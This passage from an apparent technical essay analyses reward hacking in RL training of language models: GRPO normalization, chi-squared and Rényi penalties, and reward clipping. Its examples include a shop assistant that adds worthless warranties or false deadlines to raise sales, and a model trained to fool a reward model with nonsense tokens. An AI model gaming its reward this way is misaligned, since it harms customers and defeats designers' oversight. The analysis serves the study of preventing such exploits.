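The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. A small improvement on a prompt that rarely leads to a sale therefore counts five times as much as the same improvement on one that leads to a sale half the time. With groups of 16, the ratio is only about two under Davis and Recht's exact formula, because many groups contain no sale and provide no training signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the change in the objective to dividing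 by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average does not change the objective. Davis and Recht see no particular reason to prefer the arcsine to plain p.

When rewards are amounts, the division gives every group a similar influence, whether its replies differ by pennies or by thousands of pounds. If fifteen replies earn £30 and one earns £30.01, the reply with the extra penny scores 3.87, the same as the £15,000 order did. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division hurts when a learned model supplies noisy rewards that lie close together, because training amplifies the noise. Leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the replies. With yes-or-no rewards for mathematics, leaving it out made little difference.

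The same amplification can strengthen a small exploit. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* studies agents that get a small, bounded extra reward for their predictions. When every attempt in a group fails at the main task, this extra reward accounts for most of the differences in reward between attempts. Normalization scales those differences up until they dominate the update, so the extra reward can take over training despite its bound.

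*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The reply with the higher reward scores 1 and the other scores −1, as they would if training used ranks. When rewards have a heavy tail, larger groups come close to having a single winner, because the top reward is much larger than the rest.

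Groups are also hard to use with live outcomes, because a real customer sees only one reply and the shop can't observe what sixteen replies to that customer would have earned. The shop can compare different customers, but then the rewards again depend partly on who happened to write in. It can instead use a reward model or simulated customers, but these have errors of their own.

### Penalties on large probability ratios

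Another approach leaves the reward alone and replaces the KL penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become, so an action that becomes ten million times as likely counts for only 16. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ² = average, over the trained policy's actions, of (new probability / old probability) − 1.

The same action now counts for ten million. The next table applies this to the construction with c = 10, which raises the average error by 15 to 30 in these cases.

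| Tail index of the error | χ² at t = 1,000 | χ² at t = 1,000,000 | χ² at t = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 100 million | 100 billion |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

The chi-squared penalty works when α = 3, because rarer exploits incur a larger penalty. When α = 1.5, the penalty keeps shrinking as exploits get rarer, so it fails just as KL does. The threshold is α = 2, because chi-squared protects against errors with finite variance.

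Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true value. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · [gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a policy that raises U by 0.8 standard deviations must raise V by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If it raises U by less than 0.44, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that V rises at all. Unlike the reassuring theorem for light tails under KL, this result doesn't assume that error and true value are independent, so it also applies to an assistant that misleads people, as long as designers know r.

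The guarantee requires both U and V to have finite variance. Spending at eBay is borderline, with a tail index near 2, although the variance that matters is across the assistant's replies. Even a finite variance is a problem if it is enormous. Laidlaw and colleagues set the penalty in proportion to the standard deviation of U, so a few huge rewards would make the penalty strong enough to stop ordinary learning.

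They compare policies by the situations that result as well as by the actions taken. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the actions but gradually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Chatbot |
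|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 | Same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 | Same as on actions |

In glucose control, including the situations in the penalty mattered far more than replacing KL with chi-squared. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the spread between KL training runs. The researchers also chose each method's penalty strength by the true reward it achieved, which a real designer can't observe. None of these experiments tested heavy tails, where the two divergences should differ most.

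Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak in the worst case. They train against the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and get the tighter bound

gain in V ≥ r · (gain in U) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in U)²).

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.40 to 0.46. The guaranteed gain still becomes positive at exactly the same point, so this doesn't certify any policy that the first bound could not. In their experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

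### Rényi penalties

KL and chi-squared belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. The divergence of order k is

D = ln(average of (new probability / old probability)^(k − 1)) / (k − 1),

where the average is again over the trained policy's actions. As k approaches 1 this becomes KL. At k = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as k grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

Under a limit on KL, the best policy multiplies each reply's old probability by an exponential function of its reward. Zhang and colleagues show that a Rényi limit replaces the exponential with

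(reward − threshold)^(1/(k − 1)),

and drops every reply below the threshold. At order 2, a reply that beats the threshold by 1,000 gets 1,000 times the weight of one that beats it by 1. At order 4, it gets ten times the weight.

Their main theorem states that if rewards have a Weibull-type tail, with exponent θ, then

rise in average reward ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · [D + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where C is the scale of the rewards and c depends on k and θ. No policy with a limited Rényi divergence can therefore have an unlimited proxy reward. The bound is loose, though. For θ = ½ and k = 2, the constants in the proof allow a rise of about 335 times C even when the policy has not changed at all. The theorem shows that the rise is finite, but not that it is small, and it puts no lower limit on true value.

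It also doesn't cover power laws. Repeating the construction for a Pareto tail shows that order k gives protection only if

α > k / (k − 1).

Order 2 needs α above 2, order 4 needs α above 1.33, and order 10 needs α above 1.11. For a tail like the 1.15 estimated for Bing's success rate, the order would have to be at least 8. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting the largest ratio, which works for any tail with a finite mean. If no reply can become more than 100 times as likely, the average of the positive errors can't grow more than a hundredfold.

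Zhang and colleagues tested their penalties in the experiment described earlier, where they created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to powers of up to 10. The stronger reward model's scores had eventually collapsed under KL, but they usually rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

However, the comparison favours the higher orders because all runs used β = 1. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so the same β is a stricter penalty at order 10 than under KL. A KL run with a larger β might also have been steady. The researchers also tested rewards with added heavy-tailed noise, but they report results only for orders 2 to 10, not for KL.

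The training method was GRPO with four replies per prompt. If it used the standard normalization, no reply could score more than √3 (about 1.73). The collapse under KL happened anyway, which would suggest that limiting scores doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. With that normalization, raising rewards to the eighth power would have worked mainly by giving nearly all the credit to the best of the four replies.

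In a newer experiment, Zhang and colleagues produced extreme rewards without transforming the scores. They trained a model to attack a reward model with token sequences that could be nonsense as text. The reward model saw only these tokens, not the prompt. Under KL, the attacked reward model's scores developed a longer upper tail, while another reward model's scores rose and then fell. Under orders 2 and 4, both sets of scores tended to rise together and level off. They compared the tails with a normal distribution, which can't establish that the tails were heavy, and the setup made nonsense unusually easy to reward.

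Strict penalties also block good changes. If the base policy gives an excellent reply once in a million conversations, a limit of 100 on the ratio lets the trained policy give it at most once in 10,000. These penalties suit a base policy that already behaves well fairly often.

### Large losses and real successes

Limiting the reward does most harm when extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward should be its profit. If its designers clip that reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to make a huge gain larger or a huge loss smaller, as long as the result stays outside the range.

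An agent that sells insurance against market crashes might earn £1,000 on 99 days out of 100 and lose £500,000 on the other, an average loss of £4,010 a day. Clipping its daily reward to between −£1,000 and £1,000 turns this into an apparent average gain of £980 a day. Training would then favour this strategy over one that earns £500 every day.

The raw reward had no error, because the owners want only profit. After clipping, the reward on the day of the crash is −£1,000 while the true value is −£500,000, an error of £499,000. Clipping has given the error an upper tail as heavy as that of the losses. Capping only the gains would avoid this, but the agent would then undervalue rare large profits.

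Kwa and colleagues note that clipping can be harmless when the raw reward was never the real goal. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari games clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1. For a shop, revenue is partly the real goal. Suppose one style of reply leads one customer in ten to buy a £100 coffee grinder, another leads one in twenty to buy a £2,000 espresso machine, and every customer is satisfied. The first style brings in an average of £10 per conversation and the second £100. If the reward is capped at £100 per conversation, the first still averages £10 but the second averages only £5, so the assistant learns to sell grinders.

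ShareChat accepted a similar drawback when it adopted a metric that gives less weight to changes among its heaviest spenders. Facebook's cap of 60 on the live-video multiplier was narrower, since it limited only one component of a post's score.

### Exploits that stay under the cap

A cap on the reward doesn't prevent exploits that stay below it. Suppose one conversation in ten ends with the sale of a £30 kettle, and the assistant learns to add a worthless £6 warranty to every order. Average spending per conversation rises 20%, from £3.00 to £3.60, and each buyer loses £6. A £100 cap has no effect because no order exceeds £36.

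The cap even makes the trick more attractive compared with honest large sales, because it reduces the reward for selling someone a suitable £400 machine from that of 67 warranties to that of 17.

Capping the reward may also tempt the designers to weaken the KL penalty, since they no longer need a huge β to guard against enormous orders. If the base policy offered the warranty in 1% of conversations, always offering it adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence and gains £0.60 per conversation. A β above about 0.13 would mostly prevent the policy from making that change, but a β of 0.1 would be too weak.

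Other transformations only partly change the result. Taking the logarithm reduces the gain from 20% to about 5%. A yes-or-no reward for a sale excludes the warranty, but it still reinforces a false deadline that turns a refusal into a purchase. Group normalization can make matters worse. If sixteen customers each buy the same kettle and one also buys the warranty, the reply that sold the warranty gets the highest possible score.
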